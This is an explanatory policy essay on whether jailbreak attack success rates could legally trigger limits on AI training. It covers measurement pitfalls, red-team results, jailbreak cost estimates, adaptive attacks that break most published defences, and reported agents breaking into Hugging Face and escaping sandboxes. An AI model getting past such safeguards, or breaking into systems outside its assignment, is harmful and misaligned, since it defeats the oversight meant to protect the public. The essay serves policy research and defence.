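# Attack success rates as legal triggers for restricting AI training

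## The proposed rule and the terms it uses

An attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of attempts to make an AI system do something harmful that succeed. Researchers and AI companies use it to compare models and to check whether a new protection works. It could also serve as a legal trigger, requiring a company whose ASR exceeded a fixed limit to stop, delay or shrink the training of its next model until the rate fell. No known law works like this, though governments do attach duties to other numbers, chiefly the amount of computation used to train a model. In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after reports that outside researchers had bypassed its protections, as the think tank CNAS recounts in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026).

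### Red teaming, safeguards and jailbreaks

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. The practice comes from computer security. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) defines a red team in that field as a group "authorized to emulate an adversary's attack". To red-team a language model, testers mostly write prompts. In an explainer for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Andrew Eichen describes testers who probe a model for harmful or illegal output so that its developer can fix the problems they find.

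A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and many add classifiers, which are separate programs that flag dangerous material in the user's messages or the model's replies. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards. CNAS distinguishes universal jailbreaks, where the same added text works on many requests, from jailbreaks that work on only one request or a few.

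Much red teaming looks only for examples and doesn't produce a percentage, and one alarming example can be enough for its purpose. The US order on Fable 5 followed a report of that kind. To get a rate, testers list attack goals, each of them a harmful request that they will try to get the model to fulfil. They attack, and a person or program marks each response as a success or a failure. If the testers achieve 14 of 200 goals, the ASR over goals is 7%. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a critique by Microsoft researchers (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), points out that the name is slightly misleading, because published ASRs usually count the goals that attackers reached, not the attacks that worked. Forty failed attempts and one success at the same request may therefore count as a single success.

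The rule also depends on the distinction between training and release. In training, a developer runs huge quantities of data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, usually on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Release comes later, when the developer offers the finished model through an app or a programming interface, or publishes the weights for anyone to download. Before release there is a period of internal use, when only the developer's own staff run the model. A restriction on training prevents a model from being created at all, rather than just keeping a finished one from the public. Nobody can red-team a model that does not exist yet, so a rule that makes training depend on an ASR has to use an older model's ASR to decide whether to restrict the training of its successor.

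### The example rule

The following rule is invented, and no legislature has considered it:

> A developer may not start a training run above 10^26 operations while its current flagship model has an attack success rate above 5% on a designated test of chemical, biological and cyber misuse.

An operation is one step of arithmetic inside a chip. Several laws and bills use 10^26 operations (a hundred million billion billion) as the cutoff for identifying the largest models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and puts whoever surpasses the value under more scrutiny. The example rule contains two such comparisons. The ASR determines whether the restriction is in force, and the amount of computation determines which training runs it applies to.

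Suppose a developer plans a run of 3 × 10^26 operations, and testers achieve 14 of 200 goals against its flagship model. The rule prohibits the run because the attack success rate is 7%. The developer then improves its filters, and the testers achieve only 8 of 200 goals in a retest. The run may now start because the rate has fallen to 4%. The developer could have started a smaller run of 5 × 10^25 operations at any time.

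Any rule of this type has to fix eight things, and the example rule as worded fixes only some of them.

| Part | What the rule has to settle | In the example rule |
|---|---|---|
| System tested | Which model, and whether with or without the filters around it | The "current flagship"; nothing on filters |
| Goals | Which harmful requests, and how many | Three fields of misuse; the list is left to the test |
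| Attack budget | The attempts, time, money, skill and access that attackers get | Left to the test |
| Judge | Who or what decides that a response counts as a success | Left to the test |
| Estimate | Which statistic represents the result, and how it allows for error | "An attack success rate", otherwise open |
| Cut-off | The value that triggers the restriction | Above 5% |
| Consequence | What the developer may not do | Start a run above 10^26 operations |
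| Lifting the restriction | What ends it, and who may call for a new test | Implied: a result of 5% or less |

Much of the law's effect would depend on who designs the test, partly because the designer would set the attack budget, including how much time attackers get. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that every frontier system could still be jailbroken, although for some models the time needed to find a jailbreak had grown from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Attackers with unlimited time would presumably push most current models over a 5% threshold, while some of the same models would pass if attackers had only one hour.

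The choice of statistic is also not obvious. MLCommons, a consortium that writes benchmarks, has published an early jailbreak test that could in principle serve as a designated test. Its headline figure is a system's share of acceptable answers without jailbreaks minus its share under publicly known jailbreaks, rather than an ASR. A system that complies with harmful requests even when nobody attacks it could show a small gap, so the gap alone would be a poor trigger.

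The number of goals matters because the example rule concerns catastrophes, which are rare. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how far a single result can shift belief about a model's safety under a fixed testing budget, then audited eight existing test suites. The suites were large enough to assess common harms but several orders of magnitude too small to assess rare, catastrophic ones. The calculation assumes a fixed scoring rule and roughly independent trials. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a pass under the example rule as proof of safety.

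### The case for a number and the main doubt

A fixed number is attractive because everyone knows it beforehand. A developer can run the designated test privately to see where it stands, a second team can repeat the test, and a court can decide whether 7 is more than 5 without a theory of AI risk. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025), Chris Painter, policy director of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous capabilities, makes a related argument for commitments that companies write before they have the result. He says people who think the danger is remote have little reason to object, because if they are right, the condition is never met and nobody has to do anything. He also reports that managers hire for safety work once it might hold up the next model. Painter is discussing thresholds for what a model can do, and his first argument applies poorly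 to ASR because attackers already get through today. His point about hiring fits better, since under the example rule the next large training run would depend directly on the people who build the safeguards.

The main doubt is that the number depends on the test as much as on the model. If a model gives in to a forbidden request once in 1,000 tries and each goal gets one attempt, the expected ASR is 0.1%. If each goal gets 100 independent attempts and counts as achieved when any of them works, the expected ASR is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. The same model, with the same goals and judge, passes the first test and fails the second. A similar gap appeared in practice with Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model. An earlier study sent it 160 supposedly harmful requests once each, with no jailbreak, and reported a success rate of 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests 50 times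 each, at a setting that makes the model's answers more random, and reached 83%, still with no jailbreak. (They used a different judge, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.) Some of the 160 requests were also harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. A statute could meet much of this objection by prescribing one detailed test for everybody. Legislators would then have to defend their choice of test, and the 5% limit would be meaningful only for that test.

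Eichen's explainer for the IAPP, from about 2024, gives one reason regulators had mostly avoided such figures until then. A generative model's output varies with context and small changes in wording, so governments tended to name the outcomes they feared and require independent testers to look for them, without setting a passing score.

### Attacks on models and attacks by models

In the example rule, people attack the model. Another kind of test measures how often a model, working as an agent with tools, breaks into other computer systems. That result is also a percentage of successful attacks, but it describes the model's skill or conduct rather than the strength of its safeguards.

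News coverage in 2026 conflated the two. In July, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the incident prompted much of the legislation that followed. CyberScoop's podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the recent escapes from sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) happened during tests of cyber capability run with the guardrails off. Such tests have no safeguards for a user to break, so an ASR as defined in the example rule would have given no warning. Conversely, a small model may be vulnerable to every jailbreak and still be too weak to break into anything. A legislature worried about another break-in like the one at Hugging Face would need a different measure, such as the share of test runs in which a model attacks something outside its assignment.

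### Whether such a rule exists

Five searches in autumn 2026 (three of the web, one of news and one of research preprints) found no law, bill or published proposal that ties an attack success rate to a restriction on training. They could have missed an obscure bill or an untranslated text. They did find several rules and proposals that contain some parts of such a rule.

China has the numerical rule closest to the example rule. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, covers companies that offer generative AI to the public. Under its annex of reference test methods, a model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The first figure allows a 5% failure rate, the same as the example rule. The second stops a developer from lowering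 its ASR by making the model refuse almost everything, which the example rule would allow. But the refusal test samples at least 300 questions from each of two prepared banks, with no attacker who reworks a question after a refusal, and the result bears on whether the service complies, not on whether the company may train. The standard's numerical limit on training concerns data: a company may not train on a source if more than 5% of the content sampled from it is illegal or "unhealthy".

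American bills come closer to the proposed rule in the restrictions they would allow. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the Canary Institute's blog. The Secretary would first have to make a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, which means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. A high ASR might be evidence for such a finding, but it would not require the Secretary to make one, and the Secretary could still make one if the ASR were low. A "kill switch" bill from Representatives Lieu and Moran would give emergency powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, and its triggers include concealment by the model itself, according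 to *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action* from the Office of Rep. Lieu.

A 2025 bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, combines red teaming with a ban on deployment. The Department of Energy would attack models with techniques at least as strong as the jailbreaks it expects from real adversaries. Companies that stayed out of the programme or violated the ban would pay at least $1 million a day. The ban applies to deployment, so training could continue.

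Lawmakers and researchers have proposed restricting training based on conditions other than attack success rates. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety protocols before training began, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who submit to oversight be allowed to train potentially risky frontier systems, with the amount of computation determining which runs need permission. *Coordinated Pausing* is closer to the example rule because a test result would halt development: developers would pause together once one of them found a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities. However, that test measures the model's capabilities rather than the strength of its safeguards, which the example rule uses. Developers' own frameworks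 do set standards for safeguards, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that requires only that attackers be "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" dangerous information and gives no percentage.

The searches found one use of a 5% ASR threshold. Failure First's *EU AI Act Compliance Assessment*, published on a private website, rates AI providers against the European Union's AI Act and treats an ASR above 5% as a sign of inadequate risk management under Article 9. It gave one provider a red rating for an ASR of 33.8% over 145 results. The threshold is the site's own interpretation of Article 9, and the site labels the assessment a research output, not legal advice.

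## What an attack success rate counts

Before a legislature can limit an attack success rate to 5%, it has to decide which rate it means. Published rates differ in what testers count as a success, which requests they use, and how many times they try each request.

### The rate as an estimate

Chouldechova and colleagues compare an ASR to the result of a drug trial. If 65% of the patients in a trial survive for three years, the figure matters to doctors because it estimates how future patients will do. In the same way, 14 successes on 200 goals is a fact about those 200 goals, whereas a regulator wants to know about requests that were not on the list. The ASR is an estimate of a probability, and that probability depends on three choices:

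- the success criterion *s*, which takes a request and a response and returns 1 if the response is harmful in the relevant sense and 0 if it isn't;
- the goal distribution *D*, meaning the population of harmful requests from which the test's goals come;
- the conditions *C*, which cover the attackers' knowledge, access and resources.

Draw a goal *g* at random from *D*, attack the model under conditions *C*, and call the response *r*. The attack success probability is then

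α = Pr[*s*(*r*, *g*) = 1].

Testers never observe α directly. They have a finite list of goals in place of *D*, and a judge that only approximates *s*.

On this account, a comparison of two ASRs is sound if it meets two requirements. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that it must make sense to compare the two underlying probabilities. A new drug's two-year survival rate could be higher than an old drug's three-year rate without the new drug being better. The second is measurement validity, which means that each ASR must accurately measure the probability it stands for. Even an accurate ASR can be irrelevant to safety if harm is badly defined, as it would be if testers counted any response containing the word "hibiscus" as harmful.

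The requirements for comparing two rates matter even though the example rule compares each rate with a fixed number, because the rule holds every developer to the same 5% and lets a developer's second result replace its first. If one developer's 4% comes from one attempt per goal and another's 7% comes from a hundred, the rule stops only the second developer, whose model may well be safer.

### From one attempt to many

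Suppose that a single attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if the attempts are independent, *K* of them all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

If *p* is the same for every goal, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K* is also the expected any-of-K rate, the share of goals on which at least one of *K* attempts succeeds. The one-shot rate is the case *K* = 1. With *p* = 1% and *K* = 392, the expected rate is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%.

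By the same formula, a model with an any-of-100 rate of 5% has a *p* of 1 − 0.95^(1/100), or about 0.05%, which is one success in roughly 2,000 attempts. A statutory "5%" could thus mean one success in 20 attempts or about one in 2,000, depending on whether it applies to each attempt or to any of 100 attempts.

The number 392 comes from a 2023 study of Llama 2 13B Chat, an older open model. The study reported an ASR of 0.89 for its own attack method and 0.31 for an established one, and concluded that the new method was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined the two procedures. The new method drew 392 responses to each request, eight at each of 49 settings for how the model picks its words, and a scoring program chose the most promising response for the judge. The established method took a long time to prepare each attack but drew only one response. So the 0.89 is in effect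 the rate at which at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 0.31 is the success rate for a single response. The new method may still be better, but we can't conclude that from these two figures.

They then reran part of the study and drew 49 responses per request at each setting. The one-shot rate stayed near 20% at almost every setting, while the any-of-49 rate climbed as the settings became more random. More randomness made success less likely on many requests, but it raised the chance on others from almost zero to a small one, and a small chance on each try makes at least one success in 49 tries much more likely.

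Resending a plain request many times can work almost as well as a purpose-built jailbreak. The 83% success rate from doing this to Llama 2 7B Chat nearly matched the best result in the study that supplied the requests, which tested 17 jailbreak methods. The best method reached 88%, also with about 50 tries per goal but under a different judge, and many of the others stayed below 60%. When a test counts a success if any of 50 tries works, a high rate could come from the jailbreak method or just from the number of tries. Testers can't tell which unless they also resend the plain requests equally often. The distinction may matter little to a regulator, since a persistent attacker gets the same dangerous answer, but it matters more to a developer who has to decide what to repair.

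### Goals of unequal difficulty

The conversion between one-shot and any-of-K rates fails when some goals are easier than others. Suppose attacks on model X always succeed for 5 of 100 goals and never for the other 95, while attacks on model Y succeed about once in 200 tries for every goal. With one attempt per goal, the expected rate is 5% for X and 0.5% for Y. With 100 attempts per goal, X stays at 5% and Y rises to about 39%, which reverses their ranking.

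An any-of-100 rate of 5% can therefore correspond to a one-shot rate anywhere from 0.05%, if all goals are equally hard, to 5%, if they split as they do for X. The formula gives the highest any-of-K rate possible for a given one-shot rate, because repeat successes on an easy goal don't add to the count.

Published results for recent models fit this pattern. They come from tests of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that a model processes, such as a web page. The example rule doesn't cover prompt injection, but the arithmetic is the same. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column shows the formula's result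 for each one-shot rate.

| Model | One-shot rate | Attempts | Measured any-of-K rate | Rate if all goals were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, one setting, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

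The measured rates are all lower than the formula gives. Attackers who learn from their failures would raise the rates, so the gap most likely exists because some goals are harder to achieve than others. Under a 5% limit, Opus 4.8 would pass with one attempt per goal and fail with 15.

A regulator could save money by running a modest number of attempts and calculating the rest, but the result may be too low. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 159 harmful requests with three attack methods, two older models and two judges. The simple approach estimates *p* separately for each request from 100 attempts, applies the formula to each and averages the results. It missed the true any-of-1,000 rate by 12 percentage points on average and was too low in 11 of the 12 combinations of method, model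 and judge.

Rare successes explain much of the error. If one attempt in 500 succeeds on some goal, 100 attempts will all fail about 82% of the time. The estimated chance of success is then zero, although 1,000 attempts would have an 86% chance of at least one success.

Their alternative assumes that the values of *p* follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1. For large *N*, the any-of-N rate is then roughly 1 − *c* × *N*^(−*a*), where *a* and *c* depend on the attack, the model, the judge and the list of goals. The share of goals not yet achieved shrinks more slowly than it would if all goals were equally difficult, because the attack tends to succeed on the easy ones first. With the same 100 attempts per goal, this method was off by only 1.7 points. However, every true rate in that comparison was above 70%, so the result doesn't establish that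 the method works as well near 5%. Running all the attempts would be safer for a legal limit.

### Which requests, under which conditions

The choice of requests can change the rate just as much. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues re-sent 50 times were written for an earlier study, with ten supposed violations for each of 16 categories in AI companies' usage policies. Without any jailbreak, the older models in that study had overall success rates of up to 52%, and rates of 80% to 94% in a few categories, such as adult content.

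The audit examined the ten requests about political activities. One would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied, seven were borderline, and two would not break it. Many of the ten asked whether the model *could* write campaign material, so a judge might count a simple "yes" as a successful attack. Yet the original study had highlighted politics as the category where attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded most often, at over 80%.

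Including harmless requests in the test raises the rate, and including requests that every model refuses lowers it. Whoever writes the list of requests could bring a model's rate under 5% by padding the list with crude ones. The remedy is to draw the requests from a defined population and have experts check before the test that fulfilling each one would meet the success criterion.

The example rule also combines three fields into one rate. Suppose a test has 150 cyber goals, 25 chemical ones and 25 biological ones. A model could fail on 10 of the biological goals (40%) and no others. Its overall rate would be 5%, so the developer could start the next training run. Separate rates for each field would fix this, but a higher rate in biology than in cyber would not prove that the biological safeguards were weaker. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that current practice has no principled way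 to make the goals in different fields equally difficult.

The success rate also depends on the test conditions. VentureBeat reports that prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. The 17.8% in the table comes from a system where the same model used a graphical interface. Added safeguards lowered that system's rate of at least one success in 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, so a rule has to state whether testers attack the model alone or the product with its safeguards. The rule also has to define an attempt, which could be a single message or a longer conversation. Cisco (2026) tested models both ways, and the two rates differed by as much as 55 points for Gemini 3 Pro and by 35 points in the opposite direction for Amazon's Nova Lite.

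### Goals, universal jailbreaks or the drop from baseline

A rule could also count universal jailbreaks instead of single goals. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, takes this approach. It requires a universal jailbreak to work on over 75% of the goals in a field, and it compares what reliable jailbreaks of four leading models would cost an attacker. A reusable attack is more worrying than scattered single successes because thousands of people can copy it once one person has found it.

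*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) shows how far the two counts can differ. The experiment tested 36 variants of one attack on Mistral-7B, a small open model, with 100 goals. The average variant succeeded on 16% of the goals, the best variant succeeded on 81%, and each goal was achieved by at least one variant. So 16%, 81% and 100% are all correct attack success rates for the same model. The 100% is the relevant figure for a rule that counts single goals, and the 81% is the relevant figure in a search for a universal jailbreak. Part of that 81% may be luck, because the variant that does best on one set of goals will usually do somewhat worse on another. Testers should therefore choose the attack on one set of goals and score it on a second.

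If the rule counted universal jailbreaks, the natural threshold would be one, and a percentage of goals would appear only in the definition of a universal jailbreak. The result would depend heavily on how long the testers searched.

The third candidate is the drop from baseline safety, where the baseline is how a model responds to plainly worded harmful requests. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) measured this drop on eight open-weight models, three with at most 31 billion parameters and five larger. They sent each model 264 requests, 24 in each of 11 categories of harm, both plainly and after rewriting them with known jailbreak techniques. The published results cover eleven techniques. Each test was one message and one reply, and an automated judge applied the same standard to both sets of replies.

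Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% with plain requests to 18.65% under attack. The drop in acceptable responses, which MLCommons calls the Resilience Gap, was 7.57 percentage points. The judge made enough mistakes that none of these figures is precise. The 18.65% is also a share of responses, and the share of goals on which at least one technique worked would probably be higher.

The 11.08% is also not an estimate of how often models comply with harmful requests in general. The team began with about 12,000 requests and tried them on 12 models. It kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two models, ranked them by how many models had answered safely, and had two reviewers pick 24 in each category from the top 75. This filtering suits a benchmark that needs requests on which attacks can make a difference, but it would make a 5% limit much harder to meet than it would be on an unfiltered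 list.

The gap in version 0.5 of the benchmark, from October 2025, was 19.8 points, and MLCommons found that all 39 models it tested did worse under attack. Version 1.0 used different models, requests, attacks and judges, so the fall to 7.57 points doesn't show that models have become more resistant. For the three smaller models in version 1.0, the average gap was still about 21 points. A developer could fail one version of a designated test and pass the next only because the test changed.

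The advantage of subtracting the baseline is that it cancels out harmless requests on the list, which the model answers with or without a jailbreak. Unfortunately, it also cancels out dangerous requests that the model fulfils for anyone who asks. In the MLCommons results, unsafe responses rose under attack from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime and from 17.71% to 20.60% for privacy. The attacked models did slightly worse on privacy, yet the gap for violent crime is five times as large, mainly because the models refused those requests so reliably without an attack. MLCommons bases its own grades on the rate of unsafe responses, compared with a reference model, and reports the gap alongside them.

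Three invented models, each with 200 goals, show how the choice of count would change the outcome.

| Model | Goals achieved with plain requests | Goals achieved under attack | Universal jailbreaks found | Drop from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 (1%) | 14 (7%) | 0 | 6 points |
| B | 2 (1%) | 160 (80%), all with one attack | 1 | 79 points |
| C | 50 (25%) | 52 (26%) | 0 | 1 point |

A 5% limit on goals would catch all three. A ban on universal jailbreaks would catch only B, and a 5-point limit on the drop would catch A and B. Model C would pass both alternative tests even though it fulfils a quarter of the harmful requests without any attack. The count of single goals therefore fits the example rule best, although it does not distinguish A's scattered failures from B's wholesale failure. The other two figures could accompany it as evidence of how serious a failure is and where it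 comes from.

### Wording for the example rule

A workable version of the rule has to name the unit, the number of attempts, the success criterion, the source of the goals and the system under attack. The 100 attempts below are as much an invention as the 5%, and they make the rule far stricter than a one-shot limit of 5%:

> A developer may not start a training run above 10^26 operations while its current flagship model has an any-of-100 attack success rate above 5% in chemical, biological or cyber misuse. The rate in each field is the share of goals for which at least one of 100 attempts produces a response that meets the published success criterion. An attempt is one conversation with the model as the developer offers it to users, filters included. Testers draw the goals at random from a bank, and experts have confirmed that fulfilling any goal in the bank would meet the criterion. Testers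 use the same version of the test and the same attack budget for every developer and every retest.

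## How the attacker's skill and budget change the rate

The reworded example rule allows 100 attempts at each goal but doesn't specify who makes them or limit their preparation. An attacker could spend months perfecting a jailbreak on practice goals and then need only one attempt at each goal in the test. Two teams could therefore follow the rule exactly and report very different rates for the same model.

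### The same models under three kinds of attack

FAR.AI's tests in June and July 2026 show how large the difference can be. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on four flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These can combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks, of which the team tried 1,500. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500 from blocks that tend to work in practice.

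The test had 360 attack goals, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every attack on every goal would have cost too much, so the team narrowed the pool in stages. It first tried each attack on eight goals per field. Attacks that succeeded on at least half of the eight went on to 24 other goals, and those that succeeded on at least half of the 24 went on to all 72. An attack that passed the 75% threshold on the full 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and field. As a baseline, the team sent each goal to each model ten times without a jailbreak.

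| Model | Goals achieved with plain requests, ten tries each | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 15 of 360 (4.2%) | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 360 (0.3%) | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 360 (0.3%) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 360 | 0 | 0 |

The percentages for random and expert attacks are shares of attacks, not of goals. Suppose a rule allowed at most 5% of the attacks in a test to be universal jailbreaks. Gemini 3.1 Pro would pass if a program chose the attacks and fail badly if the expert did. Grok 4.5 would fail both tests, but with a 10% limit it too would pass one and fail the other. Both tests used the same models, goals, judge and building blocks, and differed only in how the building blocks were combined.

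The example rule counts goals instead, which makes the contrast even sharper. When the team only repeated its plain requests, Grok 4.5 complied on none of the 72 chemical goals, one of the biological goals and three of the cyber goals. Its highest rate in the rule's three fields was 4.2%, so the model would pass. Yet the random search found universal jailbreaks for it in the chemical and cyber fields. With one of these, an attacker can achieve about three quarters of the goals in that field with a single attempt at each.

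The expert mostly did better at the same weak points that the random attack found. Across the ten combinations of field and vulnerable model, the random and expert attacks had nearly the same ranking of success rates (a rank correlation of 0.93). So a cheap random search may be enough for a regulator to identify the weakest models and fields, even though it greatly understates what a skilled attacker could do.

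The 77% attack success rate for Grok 4.5 depends partly on the attacker. All 500 expert attacks came from one person, who had to spread them evenly over 23 basic strategies and did not tailor them to any model. An expert free to focus on Grok's weaknesses would probably have succeeded more often.

### What a jailbreak costs

FAR.AI also expresses the strength of safeguards in dollars. Its simplest figure is the amount that the random search spent on a model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This comes to $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which implies a total of about $3,700 for the first model and $5,000 for the second. But an attacker may need only one jailbreak, and some of the 63 that worked on Grok 4.5 may be minor variants of each other. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what an attacker would expect to spend before finding the first one.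 They imagine an attacker who takes candidate attacks from the pool in random order and does the following:

1. Try the candidate on eight goals, and drop it unless at least half succeed.
2. Give each survivor 103 attempts in total, and accept it if at least 75% succeed. The number 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation: it is enough for a statistical test to have an 80% chance of telling a true success rate of 85% from one of 75%.
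3. Stop at the first candidate that passes.

The expected cost is then

price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy factor.

In an example with invented numbers, each attempt costs 5 cents and one candidate in ten survives the first step. Every candidate uses 8 attempts, and survivors use another 95 to reach the full 103, so the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5. If 20 of 1,000 candidates are expected to pass both steps, the attacker will go through about 50 to find one, at a cost of $0.05 × 17.5 × 50, or about $44. The redundancy factor raises this estimate when successful candidates resemble each other, because ten versions of one weakness give an attacker fewer ways in than ten different weaknesses. A factor of 2 would raise it to about $88.

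By this method, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206 in four of the five fields, and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro between $307 and $581. Neither model had a universal jailbreak in biology. (FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, says that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every field, which is more than the technical report supports.)

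The formula divides by the expected number of successes, so it doesn't work when a search finds none. In that case, Timm and colleagues use 3 as the expected number. If a pool could be expected to contain three universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none would be e^(−3), or about 5%. They can therefore be 95% confident that the true expected number is below three, and that the cost is above $14,200, the figure three successes would give.

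The $14,200 figure is the same for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in all five fields and for the two weaker models in biology, so it can't be used to rank them. It depends mainly on how long the testers searched. If a search costs *S* and finds nothing, this reasoning supports a lower bound of roughly *S*/3 on the cost of a jailbreak. To show that a jailbreak costs at least $1 million, testers would have to spend about $3 million on searching.

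A law could set its threshold in dollars instead of a percentage, for example by requiring that no universal jailbreak cost less than a certain sum. Legislators could compare that sum with what the attackers they worry about can spend, and would not have to defend an arbitrary number of attempts per goal. The ranking of the models also held up when Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions.

The dollar amounts were much less stable. An attacker who skips the eight-goal screening would pay $719 instead of $102 for Grok 4.5 in the chemical field, and about $6,200 instead of $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the cyber field. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber field, the announcement gives an average cost of $24 per jailbreak, while the estimate for a first jailbreak is $206. A statute would have to specify one of these calculations in detail.

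The measure also depends on the price of using the model. A developer that doubled its prices would double the cost of a jailbreak without improving any safeguard, and a price cut would make the safeguards look weaker. The formula leaves out the attacker's labour and the cost of building the toolkit. Timm and colleagues present the figures as a way to compare models for an attacker who already has the toolkit, not as an absolute price. That seems right, and it makes the cost more useful as evidence alongside an attack success rate than as the legal trigger. If a law did use the cost as a trigger, regulators should at least set a standard price per attempt for all models.

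### Static and adaptive attacks

All 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks were static, meaning that the testers decided their content in advance. Some included a second message, but its wording did not depend on the model's reply. In an adaptive attack, the attacker keeps changing the attack in response to the model's replies until it works. FAR.AI left adaptive attacks (which it calls dynamic) for later versions of its test, because each requires a search against the live model and thousands of such searches would be too expensive.

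Timm and colleagues note that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore show only that no attack in a fixed pool of 1,500 worked reliably, and a persistent team might still get through. The reported bypass that led the US government to restrict Fable 5 came only about a month before FAR.AI tested the model. Anthropic may have changed the safeguards in between, but a single good team can also find a bypass that a large static test misses.

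*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on the size of the gap. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their methods to each one. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The team used three automated methods, in which a program repeatedly proposes attacks, scores the results and improves on the best. The fourth method was a public competition with more than 500 participants.

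Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time:

- Two defences that add protective instructions to the prompt let through as few as 1% of static attacks. Against an adaptive search, the rate was above 95%.
- One defence that trains the model on known attacks went from 2% to 96%.
- Three of four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time.
- One defence that relies on a hidden check failed 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew its design.

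The last result matters for a legal test because the test's designer has to decide how much to tell the attackers. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human red-teamers full details of the defences. This follows a traditional assumption in computer security that a defence should hold even if the attacker knows how it works.

Human participants also did better than the automated search. On a selected subset of the defences and scenarios, they together succeeded 100% of the time, and the search succeeded 69% of the time. This compares a crowd's combined efforts with one program, so it doesn't show that a typical person beats the program. It suggests that a purely automated test would miss some weaknesses that people can find.

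These rates can't be applied directly to commercial models. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence in isolation, whereas a product such as Claude Fable 5 has several layers of defence. Many of the experiments concerned prompt injection, and against some filters the attacker could see the filter's confidence score, which an ordinary user normally can't. The team also set no tight limit on computing power, because it was testing whether the defences could be broken, not how much effort that would take. Still, a jump from 1% to over 95% is large enough to undermine any rule that uses only static attacks. A developer could pass a 5% limit by training its model to recognise the attacks in the test, yet the model would remain vulnerable to variations of them.

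### Developers' own figures

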